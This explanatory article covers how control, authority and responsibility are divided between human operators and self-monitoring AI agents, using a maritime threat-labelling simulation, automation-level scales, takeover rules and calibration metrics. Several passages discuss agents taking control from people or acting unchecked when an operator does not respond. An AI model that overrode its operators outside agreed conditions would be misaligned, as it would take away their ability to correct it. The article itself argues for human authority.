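# Dividing control between people and self-monitoring AI agents

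## A self-monitoring AI teammate and what can be divided with it

A self-monitoring (or metacognitive) AI agent assesses its own performance on a task and can change its behaviour in response. Its self-assessment is usually an estimate of the probability that it is right or will succeed. If the agent can pick out the cases in which it is likely to fail, a human teammate can take those cases and leave the others to the agent. At best, the team then does better than either the person or the agent alone, which researchers call complementarity. Besides a good agent, this requires somebody to decide who does what and who answers for the result.

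In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) built a maritime surveillance simulation in which an operator watches 30 vessels on a map for 12 minutes and labels each one friendly, uncertain or suspect. Every vessel has seven features, such as whether its automatic identification system (a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity and position) is on. The operator counts the suspicious features and labels the vessel friendly if there are two or fewer, uncertain if there are three or four, and suspect if there are five or more. The features change after four minutes and again after eight, so a correct label may become wrong. An operator who rechecked every vessel after a change would have eight seconds for each.

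The agent in this case is Cognitive Shadow, a program that learns from people's past decisions and recommends what they would probably decide. A second model learns in which situations these recommendations tend to be wrong and predicts how reliable they are. So far Schulze and colleagues have tested only people working alone. They plan to add the recommendations in a second phase and a confidence value beside each recommendation in a third, so nobody yet knows whether the confidence value helps on this task.

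The category "uncertain" is easy to confuse with the agent's own doubt. A vessel with exactly three suspicious features is "uncertain" by rule, and the agent could be 99% sure of that label. It could also label a vessel friendly and attach the message "I may be wrong about this one". The agent could have reason for doubt even though the counting rule is simple. In one scenario, damaged sensors leave parts of the sea unobserved, so the count may be off. A model that learns from people's choices can also pick up their bad habits along with their skill.

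*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes how such a message might look on a screen. In its fictional scenario, a submarine's software classifies ships in a camera image and shows its confidence in each classification. It cannot classify the third vessel as civilian or military, so it displays a warning that it needs the officer's help, along with its confidence in both labels. The officer zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon. The warning was useful in this case because the officer could add a closer look and some knowledge of whaling.

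### Two levels

The usual description of self-monitoring comes from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits thinking into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level and steers it. In monitoring, information about how the task is going passes to the meta-level. The meta-level can also start an action, let it continue or stop it, which psychologists call metacognitive control. Since "control" can also mean making decisions about a ship, "self-regulation" is the safer term for what an agent does with its self-assessment.

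On the maritime watch, the object-level labels a vessel using seven features. The meta-level monitors this labelling by estimating the chance that the label is right, say 55% (an invented figure), from facts such as a missing sensor reading or a combination of features that led to errors before. If the agent then requests a fresh reading, withholds the label or passes the vessel to the operator, it is also regulating itself.

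A mechanism can monitor a system without influencing it. Nelson and Narens call such a mechanism "spylike" and do not count it as a meta-level. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) applies a similar test to AI, counting monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. A confidence score fails this test if it goes into a log file and can't be used afterwards. A score on the operator's screen is harder to classify, because the agent carries on as before and any change has to come from the person.

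Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, put the idea into symbols. They write an ordinary AI system as y = f(x), with x for the input and y for the output, and add a second function g that assesses the first. One of their forms is

g(x) ? f(x) : h(x)

which means that g inspects the input and chooses between the main function f and an alternative h. Nothing in the formula requires h to be software. Let x be a vessel's seven features, f the classifier and h the operator, and it describes a deferral: the agent's handover of a single decision to a person.

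Nelson and Narens hold that a system can use even imperfect monitoring to alter its behaviour. In an experiment they report, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure of perfect recall. They later recalled 49%. The students regulated their study as intended, but they relied on inaccurate monitoring. Nelson and Narens conclude that a researcher should treat self-reports as an optician treats a telescope, as an instrument with distortions to chart.

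*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), an overview of the field, describes a case that supports these claims. One program flagged possible errors in a language model's work with a precision of 0.488, so more than half of its alarms were false. The whole system still reached an accuracy of 0.877 because it sent the flagged cases to a stronger model. A false alarm there wastes some computation, but on the maritime watch it would use up the operator's eight seconds, and the same precision might be intolerable. This is one reason designers need separate measures of an agent's self-knowledge.

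Shakarian also shows theoretically that even a very accurate error detector may not improve a classifier's overall accuracy, because knowing that a label is wrong does not reveal which label is right. An agent that rejects "friendly" for a vessel still has to choose between "uncertain" and "suspect", so it has a reason to ask someone with better information.

None of this implies consciousness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military teams by a committee of the US National Academies, defines "AI self-awareness" in a footnote as only the ability to track performance and capabilities. Ji and colleagues also define metacognition in AI by what it does and leave out subjective awareness. Animal research supports this too. Rats, pigeons and monkeys tend to opt out of difficult choices when they can take a smaller, safer reward, and Shea, Boldt and colleagues think in *Supra-personal cognitive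 control and metacognition* (2014) that simple reinforcement learning could account for this.

### Why an agent should report its confidence

Shea and colleagues asked why humans also have an explicit kind of self-monitoring that they can put into words, when so much self-monitoring runs automatically inside one animal. They argue that explicit metacognition serves to coordinate several agents. A process inside one head can give more weight to a reliable signal without any report, but two people have no access to the reliability information in each other's heads, so someone has to select that information and broadcast it. In their example, one hunter tells another that his fix on a rabbit is pretty reliable at the moment, which is more useful than saying only that he has seen a rabbit.

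They say explicit metacognition has three functions. It makes a sense of reliability reportable, it infers reliability from weak cues when there is no direct reading, and it works out what the group should do about the answer, such as trying again or discounting one member's opinion. The best evidence they cite is that pairs of people judging what they see decide markedly better when they tell each other how confident they are.

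In the maritime team, the operator can't use the agent's reliability estimate until it appears on her screen, and the agent can't detect her doubts unless she enters them somewhere. Schulze and colleagues plan to show operators the agent's estimate in real time, but to ask for their own confidence only after each scenario, which is too late for the agent to use.

The analogy has limits. Shea and colleagues tie explicit metacognition to conscious representations and think it is probably unique to humans, so an AI version takes only the function from their theory. People also learn over years what a particular colleague means by "pretty sure", but they have no such experience with a new classifier's "70%". Shakarian lists this kind of communication between agents as a longer-term goal for the field.

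### Control, authority and responsibility

Everyday speech often uses control, authority and responsibility interchangeably, but they have separate meanings here. *Control* is deciding or acting on the task at a given moment. *Authority* is permission to exercise control or to reassign it. *Responsibility* is having to answer for an outcome, whether morally, legally or within an organisation.

Suppose a commander lets the agent label any vessel on its own when its self-assessment is at least 90%, and lets the operator overrule any label (the arrangement and figures are invented). The agent labels vessel 12 friendly with a self-assessment of 94%. The agent controls that decision. The operator has the authority to reverse it, but she is busy elsewhere and never checks the label. If vessel 12 turns out to be hostile, an inquiry will question the operator, the commander who set the threshold,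 and perhaps the people who tested the software, but not the software itself.

A minute later the agent's self-assessment for vessel 17 is 55%, so it defers, and control of that one decision passes to the operator within a second. The commander still has the authority to change the threshold and is still responsible for where he set it.

Vessel 12 also shows that a person can have formal authority without meaningful control. The National Academies committee cites five conditions for meaningful human control, set by Boardman and Butcher of a NATO working group. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The operator had freedom of choice and could affect the system, but she lacked the time and probably also the understanding.

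### Situational awareness

In a standard definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, situational awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. An operator who notices that a vessel's transponder has gone off has the first level. If she realises that this is the vessel's fifth suspicious feature, which is enough to make the vessel suspect, she has the second. She would have the third if she foresaw that the vessel would reach a convoy in ten minutes on its present course. The convoy is a hypothetical addition, since operators in the simulation only assign labels.

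Endsley defines *team* situational awareness as each member having the awareness that their own duties require. A narrower concept, *shared* situational awareness, is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what they both need to know. The operator doesn't need to know the agent's internal calculations, and the agent doesn't need her knowledge of whaling until a whaler appears. But both need the current features of each vessel and a current record of which of them is dealing with it. Otherwise, the operator may believe that the agent is watching vessel 17 when the agent has deferred it to her, leaving the vessel unwatched.

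The committee says both parties need an up-to-date model of the task, their teammate and themselves. In older automated systems the division of tasks was mostly fixed, so an operator could learn it once. When control shifts during the work, she has to keep track of who is doing what as well as the ships.

### Advice and operations

In decision support, the agent advises and a person executes, whereas in operational settings the agent itself acts as events unfold. The plans of Schulze and colleagues are decision support, because the operator selects a vessel, sees a recommendation, and enters the label herself. If the agent were allowed to enter labels itself, or to send a drone to inspect suspect vessels, the setting would become operational.

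Mistakes are harder to reverse when the agent carries out the action itself. The operator can ignore a bad recommendation and can correct a bad label, at least until someone else has acted on it. But if a drone inspects the wrong ship, nobody can recover the fuel it burned or the hour in which the right ship went uninspected. The same problem is more serious when the agent fires a weapon at the wrong target.

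Time pressure can blur the line between the settings. In the fastest operations people are "on the loop", which the committee takes to mean that nobody expects them to step in before an error occurs. They can only switch the system off afterwards or change how it behaves next time. An agent that is meant to advise can also end up making the decisions, because an operator with eight seconds per vessel may accept recommendations she has no time to check. A designer therefore has to consider how long a person actually has for each case, whatever the agent's official role.

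### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist John Flavell wrote about metacognition in 1979 in his work on child development, and computer scientists later took up the idea. *METACOG-26* (2026), a symposium announcement from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), lists the earlier meetings. AAAI held a symposium on metacognition in computation at Stanford in 2005 and a workshop on metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, in Chicago in 2008. Interest revived with large language models. Researchers from several disciplines held a Workshop on Metacognitive Prediction of AI Behavior in Arizona in November 2023, with sponsorship from the US Army Research Office, and a second one in Virginia in May 2025.

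Cambridge University Press published the proceedings of the first workshop in September 2025 as *Metacognitive Artificial Intelligence*. One chapter, *Mutual Trust in Human–AI Teams Relies on Metacognition* (2025), takes up teams directly and argues that trust between their members and metacognition depend on each other. The framework that Wei and colleagues drew from the same workshop goes by the name TRAP, for transparency, reasoning, adaptation and perception, and they attach a real failure to each:

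- *Transparency*: a language model falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment and had no way to check itself on the facts.
- *Reasoning*: a robot taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman for 20 feet.
- *Adaptation*: game-playing systems need retraining after slight changes to their environment.
- *Perception*: a robot in South Korea mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death.

The examples show where self-monitoring might help, but Wei and colleagues do not demonstrate that it would have prevented any of them. A robot that mistakes a man for a box may well do so with high confidence. TRAP is most useful to a team designer as a checklist of what the agent should monitor. On the maritime watch, the agent should monitor its perception in case a sensor is damaged, and its adaptation in case an opponent disguises hostile ships as rescue vessels.

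The next meeting is scheduled for 5–7 November 2026 in Arlington, Virginia, and its stated objectives include the relation between artificial metacognition and human operators. In his overview, Shakarian writes that most existing systems detect and correct errors in perception or in a language model's output. He finds very little work on how a system should allocate its effort or decide whether to continue a task. Monitoring is therefore more developed than self-regulation, and a handover to a person needs both.

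### Is "teammate" the right word?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to calling an AI system a teammate. According to the National Academies committee, he argues that the word promises something designers may be unable to deliver, which leaves users misled and disappointed. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances" because these names make clear that the system serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

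Some of the research on teaming supports him. Wynne and Lyons, whom the committee also cites, define an agent's "teammate-likeness" partly by how far the operator sees it as altruistic, benevolent and emotive. A ship classifier has none of these qualities. An operator who took "teammate" in its human sense might expect the agent to notice that she is overloaded, or to mention a danger outside its task. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey, describes a study of an online multiplayer game in which players often saw the AI as a tool, yet expected an AI teammate to be skilled, to communicate and to share their understanding of things. Those are high expectations, though naval operators may not share them.

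The committee answers that a team is defined by function, as a group whose members depend on one another to carry out a common goal. A soldier relies on a rifle and a map, but these are tools because neither has a role that must be coordinated with his. A search dog does have such a role, and rescuers worked with both dogs and drones after a Florida apartment building collapsed in 2021. Nobody expects a dog to search as a human would, and the committee rejects the idea that teammates must be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. It concedes that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates. It still wants to use the word "teammate" as a standard to build towards, because more capable systems need more coordination, and research on human teams offers many lessons about how to coordinate.

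*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), another survey, reports that AI teammates have improved coordination in teams. That is a reason to build such agents, whether or not people call them teammates.

The committee agrees with Shneiderman, whom it cites, that a human should be in charge. They disagree about how the word "teammate" affects people. It may help designers by making them ask what each party needs from the other, but it may also inflate users' expectations. An experiment could test the effect on users by giving two groups of operators the same agent under different names and comparing how often they accept its wrong labels.

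The committee's definition of a team is stricter than common usage. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review, includes many experiments in which one person and one AI system sort birds, boxes or deepfakes. Such a pair is a team only if the two need each other. In the maritime task, an operator who only receives recommendations could do all the work without them, so the agent is a tool. If the agent instead labels 25 vessels and defers five to her (invented numbers again), she relies on it to find the five, and it cannot finish without her. That kind of agent can fairly be called a teammate, but the name does not determine who may overrule whom.

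## Divide the tasks and decide who may reassign them

"Label the vessels" is too large a task to assign to either the operator or the agent. The agent may read transponder signals faultlessly but be unable to tell why a vessel has stopped, so a designer who gives it the whole job would also be giving it a part it does badly. It is better to split the job first, then decide who does each part and who may reassign the parts during the watch.

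*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. On the maritime watch, these are reading a vessel's seven features, counting the suspicious ones, choosing a label, and either entering the label or, if the team has a drone, sending the drone to look.

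Divided this way, the job involves very little decision-making, because a rule determines the label once the count is right. The operator can therefore help most by fixing the agent's information, for example by supplying a reading that a damaged sensor missed.

Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace part of it. They judge a level of automation first by its effects on the operator's workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and second by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. That order makes sense because a very reliable agent can leave its operator badly prepared for its rare failures.

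The National Academies committee reviewed the experiments on this problem and cited a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when all goes well but also makes people more dependent on it, so failures can do more damage. AI that gathers and integrates information for people is the least likely to cause trouble. AI that recommends decisions may help if people can easily see the basis for a recommendation. AI that runs a whole function, from data to action, leaves people furthest "out of the loop", meaning that they know too little about the situation to recover when something goes wrong. Intermediate levels of automation improve awareness somewhat, but the committee found the improvement generally too small to solve the problem.

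### Levels of automation

At the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, gave names to the eight levels of an earlier NASA scale:

| Level | What happens | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human | The person does everything without automation. | She is the loop |
| 2. Operated | The person performs every step and can use automation as a tool. | In the loop |
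| 3. Informed | The person creates and assigns tasks, and the automation executes them under strict supervision. | In the loop |
| 4. Task delegation | The automation ranks possible tasks and the person selects one. If she selects none in time, the automation goes ahead with its own proposal. | In the loop |
| 5. Play delegation | The automation picks a ready-made "play" within the person's constraints. She has a limited time to veto it before it starts. | On the loop |
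| 6. Goal delegation | The automation devises tasks to meet the person's goals and starts the best one. She can intervene only after that. | On the loop |
| 7. Mission delegation with veto | The automation pursues a mission and informs the person only if the context requires it. She can override a decision once execution has begun. | On the loop |
| 8. Mission delegation | The automation pursues a mission without updates or further interaction. | Out of the loop |

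The TNO team designed screens for levels 4 and 6, for an operator who supervises a fleet of uncrewed boats. Two naval experts worked through a scenario that grew from low urgency to an acute threat, and they did not clearly prefer either level. The team then built a mixed version. Its software gathers and interprets information at level 6, although the operator can open the unfiltered data, and it proposes ranked actions at level 4. Safety-critical actions also stay at level 4, while routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart, run at level 6.

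Two more experts evaluated this version, and the evaluations favoured different levels for different steps. The opinions of four experts are weak evidence, and nobody measured whether a team performs better this way. Still, the pattern fits the committee's advice to automate information gathering more readily than decisions. Van Tuijn and colleagues list three drawbacks: operators may misunderstand who is in control, they may rely too much on software that has already interpreted everything for them, and a system with several modes may take more effort to develop.

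Another problem is that at their level 4, which they call "human-approved execution", a safety-critical action can start either when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown runs out. An operator who is looking elsewhere would thus approve an action by doing nothing. Designers can lock critical tasks to this mode for the whole mission, but that helps little if the action still starts without a response. With eight seconds per vessel, an operator who doesn't respond is probably busy. When the countdown ends, the agent should do nothing unless the delay is more dangerous than the action.

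According to the National Academies committee, some researchers reject such scales because they think the levels assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley defend the scales, replying that levels can change during the work and that they make a vague word like "semi-autonomous" precise. A designer can use a scale to record how much the agent does at each step, but she needs something else to work out how the operator and the agent could help each other with the same step.

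### Who can help with each step

In coactive design, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, designers examine how people and machines depend on each other instead of assigning each task in isolation. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) use it in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* to find out which flying tasks an AI system can take on and which must stay with the pilot.

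The designer begins the analysis by listing the steps. For each step, she asks whether each party could do it alone, do it but not reliably, only contribute, or not do it at all. She then asks whether help from the other party would be necessary, make the result more reliable, or only speed up the work. Where help is worthwhile, she works out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do. The answers become requirements for the interface.

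Suppose that one of vessel 17's seven readings is missing (an invented case). If three of the other six features are suspicious, the full count is three or four, so the label is "uncertain" either way and the agent needs no help. If only two are suspicious, the full count is two or three, and the missing reading decides between "friendly" and "uncertain". An operator who knows the answer from a radio call can supply it if she can see which reading is missing, knows that the agent will recount when she fills it in, and has an interface that lets her enter a single feature. If the interface accepts only labels, the agent never receives the fact behind her label and will still lack it when the other features change.

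Paul and colleagues point out that military doctrine and rules of engagement may prohibit AI from performing certain functions. A designer should therefore record what the agent is able to do separately from what it is allowed to do. Otherwise, an improved version of the agent might be given a task merely because it has become good at it.

### Who may move control

The vessels' features change during the watch, so a division of work that suits minute three may overload the operator in minute five. The committee cites an experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which the level of automation mainly affected people's awareness, while the amount of time under automation mainly affected their workload. The timing of changes in control therefore matters, as well as how much control the agent has.

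The simplest arrangement is to fix the division of tasks before the watch begins. Everyone can learn it, testers can check it, and nobody has to wonder who is handling vessel 17. This arrangement fails when the load shifts in a way nobody planned for.

A fixed division can still be a fine-grained one. Two researchers connected with TNO, de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, divide the work by vessel as well as by task. A naval crew has to work out what type of craft each contact is, establish whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, assess the threat and, if necessary, use weapons. In their system the software always forms its own picture of every contact, whether or not a person is also working on it. What it does with that picture depends on one of four settings:

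- ADVICE: it shows its opinion when the operator asks.
- CONSENT: it alerts her when its picture differs from hers.
- VETO: it acts, and tells her so that she can intervene.
- SYSTEM: it takes over the task entirely.

A crew could put fishing boats near a harbour on VETO and keep every vessel near a convoy on ADVICE.

In *adaptable* automation, the operator changes such settings herself while she works, so she can prepare for each change. The committee reports that this can increase trust, awareness and acceptance. It also cites a 2021 review by Calhoun, which found that the few studies comparing adaptable automation with automation that adjusts itself generally favoured the adaptable kind.

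The drawback is that the operator has to reassign work when she has the least time to do it. De Greef and Arciszewski expect an overloaded operator to neglect this extra job. A playbook reduces the work by letting her call a prepared play, such as "take every vessel more than ten miles away", instead of changing 30 settings one by one. The committee reports that playbooks reduced workload even in conditions the plays weren't designed for.

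In *adaptive* automation, the system reassigns tasks. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) warns that information can overwhelm people in intense periods, and that they may not build up enough awareness in quiet ones. An adaptive system should therefore take work from people when they are busy and give it back when they are not. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports a test with eight naval officers in a realistic command environment, which found an overall efficiency effect of 60% and no negative side effects. That is encouraging, but such a small test could easily miss an occasional side effect.

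The system also needs to detect when a person is overloaded. Heart rate and similar signals lag behind the workload, and they may show only that someone is trying harder and coping well. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore combine the number and difficulty of the contacts, the operator's reaction times, and the number of differences between her picture of the situation and the machine's. In one of their experiments, 18 students handled 9, 19 or 34 contacts, with more hostile ones in the larger sets, and reported a higher workload at each step. The maritime watch always has 30 vessels, so the system would have to count recent changes instead of vessels.

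Using disagreement as a sign of overload is risky because it works only if the machine's picture is usually the better one. An operator who recognises a whaling harpoon and corrects several labels because of it would appear overloaded. The system might then take vessels away from the one person who understands them. A self-monitoring agent could reduce this risk by ignoring disagreements about vessels for which its self-assessment is low.

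A *working agreement* combines these arrangements. Before the watch, the people in charge write down which changes the operator may make, which the agent may propose, and which it may carry out unasked. During the watch, the agent proposes changes and the operator accepts or rejects them. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes ongoing negotiation in its definition of a human-agent team. The paper reviews 133 studies and finds much research on roles, coordination and delegation but little on how teams form or improve over the long run, which is when people would write and revise such an agreement. Negotiation takes time, since every proposal is one more decision for the operator, so it's best to do most of it beforehand and leave her only to accept or reject what the agent proposes.

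### A pilot study of proposals in the cockpit

Paul and colleagues tested this kind of proposal in STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for studying how people and AI can share tasks. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, struck ground targets, refuelled in the air and avoided missiles. They had no assistance in the reference flights. In the manual flights, they could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the dynamic flights, an AI system recommended a takeover, which they could accept or reject.

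Average performance was 64% without assistance, 81% in the manual flights and 89% in the dynamic ones. Participants missed 33%, 13% and 8% of their strikes respectively, and their workload ratings fell from 14.4 to 13.4 to 12.6 on a 20-point scale. More than two thirds of the improvement in performance came with the ordinary autopilot, without any proposals from the AI system.

The remaining improvement is hard to interpret. Each participant flew the three kinds of flight in the same order, twice, so the dynamic flights always came last in each round, when participants had practiced most. The AI system could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, which the manual autopilot could not. Paul and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor how often they accepted a recommendation. The study gives some support to assistance in general, but it can't show that pilots do better when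 the AI system proposes the handover than when they initiate it themselves.

### May the agent take control?

An attractive rule for such teams is that the agent may give up control but not take it. The operator loses a few seconds if the agent hands over a vessel unnecessarily, but if it takes one from her, it may be overruling the only person who knows the answer. Even if the agent estimates its chance of being right at 94%, that does not justify taking the vessel, because the operator's chance might be 99%.

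The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a counterexample. It takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies committee, the system is credited with saving multiple lives, though it may also increase the risk of complacency. Under the rule, it could only warn the pilot or offer to take over, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to either.

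The rule is therefore too strict, but the case for breaking it here depends on some unusual conditions. The pilot has no time left to respond. He almost certainly doesn't want to hit the ground, so the system needn't guess his goal. An unnecessary takeover may spoil a manoeuvre, but that is far less harmful than losing the aircraft because the system didn't step in. People also keep authority over the system, because they decided in advance when it may take control.

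De Greef and Arciszewski propose a similar naval safety net. It activates when a contact crosses a critical boundary before the crew has dealt with it, for example when a missile comes within a certain distance or a vessel is still unidentified at close range. These two cases deserve different treatment, because the unidentified vessel could be a fishing boat. Software could reasonably give it a provisional label, but firing at it would be much harder to justify.

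A better rule lets the agent take control only in situations that people have specified in advance, and only if waiting for a person would do more harm than an unnecessary takeover. The agent should hand control back afterwards. Paul and colleagues write that their system may bypass the pilot's choice of action in "high-pressure or time-sensitive scenarios". That could describe most of an air battle, so it is too broad to satisfy this rule.

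### Current practice

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels by their relationship to the human user. At Level 0, the system processes information without any link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, called human-AI teaming, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* lists the subdivisions, which include cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). Roughly, cooperation follows a division of tasks set in advance, while in collaboration the person and the system can revise the division as they go.

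By these definitions, a maritime agent that only recommends labels belongs to Level 1. If it enters labels and defers the doubtful ones under a fixed rule, it belongs to Level 2A. If it and the operator can redistribute vessels during the watch, it belongs to Level 2B. Regulation is still at an early stage. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for comment in November 2025, partly to prepare for future requirements on teaming. EASA (2026) put out a further draft of its technical guidance for comment until 12 August. This draft explores Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent.

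Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, traded control in daily use in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent at any time. The agent can also stop to ask a question. This arrangement comes close to the strict rule, since the agent can hand back control but needs the user's permission to act.

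Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. It concedes they may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

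Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a large sample of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to ask for approval. The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of those cases, the agent presumably should have asked but didn't detect that it needed to.

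These figures are limited because Claude itself classified the sessions, and because the frequency of its questions doesn't show whether it asked them at the right moments. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, which suits a company that sells agents. That conclusion is still hard to avoid on the maritime watch, because an operator with eight seconds per vessel can't give 30 meaningful approvals. But a developer can check code by running it before release, while the operator has no comparable test for a label.

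### An allocation for the maritime watch

In this invented example, the agent may enter labels and command one drone. Before the watch, the commander sets the self-assessment above which the agent may label a vessel alone. When many vessels change at once, the agent may propose to take over some of the operator's vessels. If she doesn't answer within ten seconds, it may relabel the ones she had chosen to take, but it must mark the new labels "unchecked". A marked label is probably less harmful than an outdated one that looks current. The agent may never take back a vessel it deferred to her, because it wasn't confident enough to keep it.

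The numbers in the table are TNO's levels of automation, except that at level 4 the drone stays where it is if the operator doesn't respond.

| Step | Who does it | Who can help | What each must observe, predict and direct | Who may reassign it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the seven features | Agent, for all 30 vessels (level 6) | Operator supplies missing readings | She sees which readings are old or missing, knows when the next ones are due and can order a new one. The agent registers what she enters. | Nobody during the watch |
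| Count the suspicious features | Agent (level 6) | Operator corrects wrong features | She sees the features behind each count, knows that a correction leads to a recount and can correct one feature at a time. | Operator, for any vessel |
| Choose the label | Agent above the commander's threshold (level 6), operator below it | Agent shows the likeliest labels; operator adds context | Both can see who has each vessel. She gets a warning when many deferrals are coming and can return a vessel with instructions. | Operator may take or return any vessel. Agent may defer one, or take one over as agreed for a surge. |
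| Enter the label | Whoever chose it | Operator can reverse the agent's entry | She sees which labels nobody has checked, knows who will act on them and can put one on hold. | Moves with the choice of label |
| Send the drone to inspect | Operator, from the agent's ranked list (level 4) | Agent gives reasons and flight times | She sees what else the drone could inspect, knows how long it will be away and can recall it. The agent sees her choice. | Commander, between watches only |
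| Keep the drone from colliding | Agent (level 6) | Operator marks areas to avoid | She sees when the agent takes over, knows when it will return control and can then set a new course. | Agent takes control for the manoeuvre and then returns it |

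## Test how well the agent knows its own limits

On the maritime watch, the agent's self-assessment determines which vessels it labels alone and which it leaves to the operator. A 90% confidence threshold won't catch wrong labels if the agent reports 95% confidence in those too. The designer therefore needs a good method for estimating the agent's confidence and enough past cases to check the estimates against.

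### Ways to build a self-assessment

The most direct way is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Shakarian describes a Sudoku system in which one neural network fills in the grid, another marks the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver corrects them. Cognitive Shadow, the program in the maritime study, also works this way. The second model is limited by its training data. If both models learn from the same records, and those contain no disguised warships, the second model can't learn that the first one mislabels them.

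Disagreement among several models doing the same task can also be a sign of error. In one system that Shakarian describes, developers trained many networks of different designs on the same data, then derived rules for which networks' disagreement tends to mean that the main model is wrong. This improves on a simple vote because some networks' disagreement is more informative than others'. The method can't detect errors that all the models share.

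Unlike an alarm, a critic model describes the suspected error in words. If the criticism is right, an operator can do more with "the course does not match the declared port" than with a score of "55%". Developers often train critics on faulty reasoning.

Consistency checks compare an output with rules that people have written or that software has extracted from training data. For example, if the agent counts four suspicious features on a vessel but labels it friendly, and a rule doesn't allow that label with that count, the check reveals an error. The check takes little computing and is easy to explain, but it won't catch a wrong label that follows the rules and is based on a false sensor reading.

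The developer can ask a language model to estimate its probability of success. She can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it generates, or train a separate estimator on records of whole runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains such an estimator, using features such as the model's uncertainty in its first steps. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a second model to predict whether the agent's next piece of code will run. If the probability is high enough, the agent runs the code. If not, it tries again with a hint, and after a set number of retries it stops and flags low confidence.

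Roboticists call this problem *proficiency self-assessment*. A robot may estimate its chances of success before a task, revise the estimate while it works, and judge the result afterwards. One method is to monitor whether its designers' assumptions still hold, such as that the floor is flat and the camera is clean, because the robot is more likely to fail when they don't. In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme to develop learning systems that could assess their competence at a task under particular conditions and express it in terms people understand. Such a system might report that it labels 95% of cargo ships correctly in clear weather and 70% in fog (invented figures), which is more informative for a commander than a single average across all conditions.

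### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Every method gives the tester a list of cases, each with a stated confidence c between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for three measures computed from such a list.

*Calibration error* compares confidence with the success rate. The tester sorts the N cases into bins by confidence and takes the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin. She then averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of cases n:

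calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − mean confidence_b|

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. If every success is paired with every failure, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, with ties normally counted as half. Guessing gives about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

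Papers differ in how they report these measures. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the first two from 1 so that a higher score is always better. Their printed formula for AUROC counts ties as 0, so an agent with the same confidence in every case would score 0 instead of 0.5.

Now take two invented agents that each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on its 70 successes | 70% | 90% |
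| Confidence on its 30 failures | 70% | 60% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.115 |

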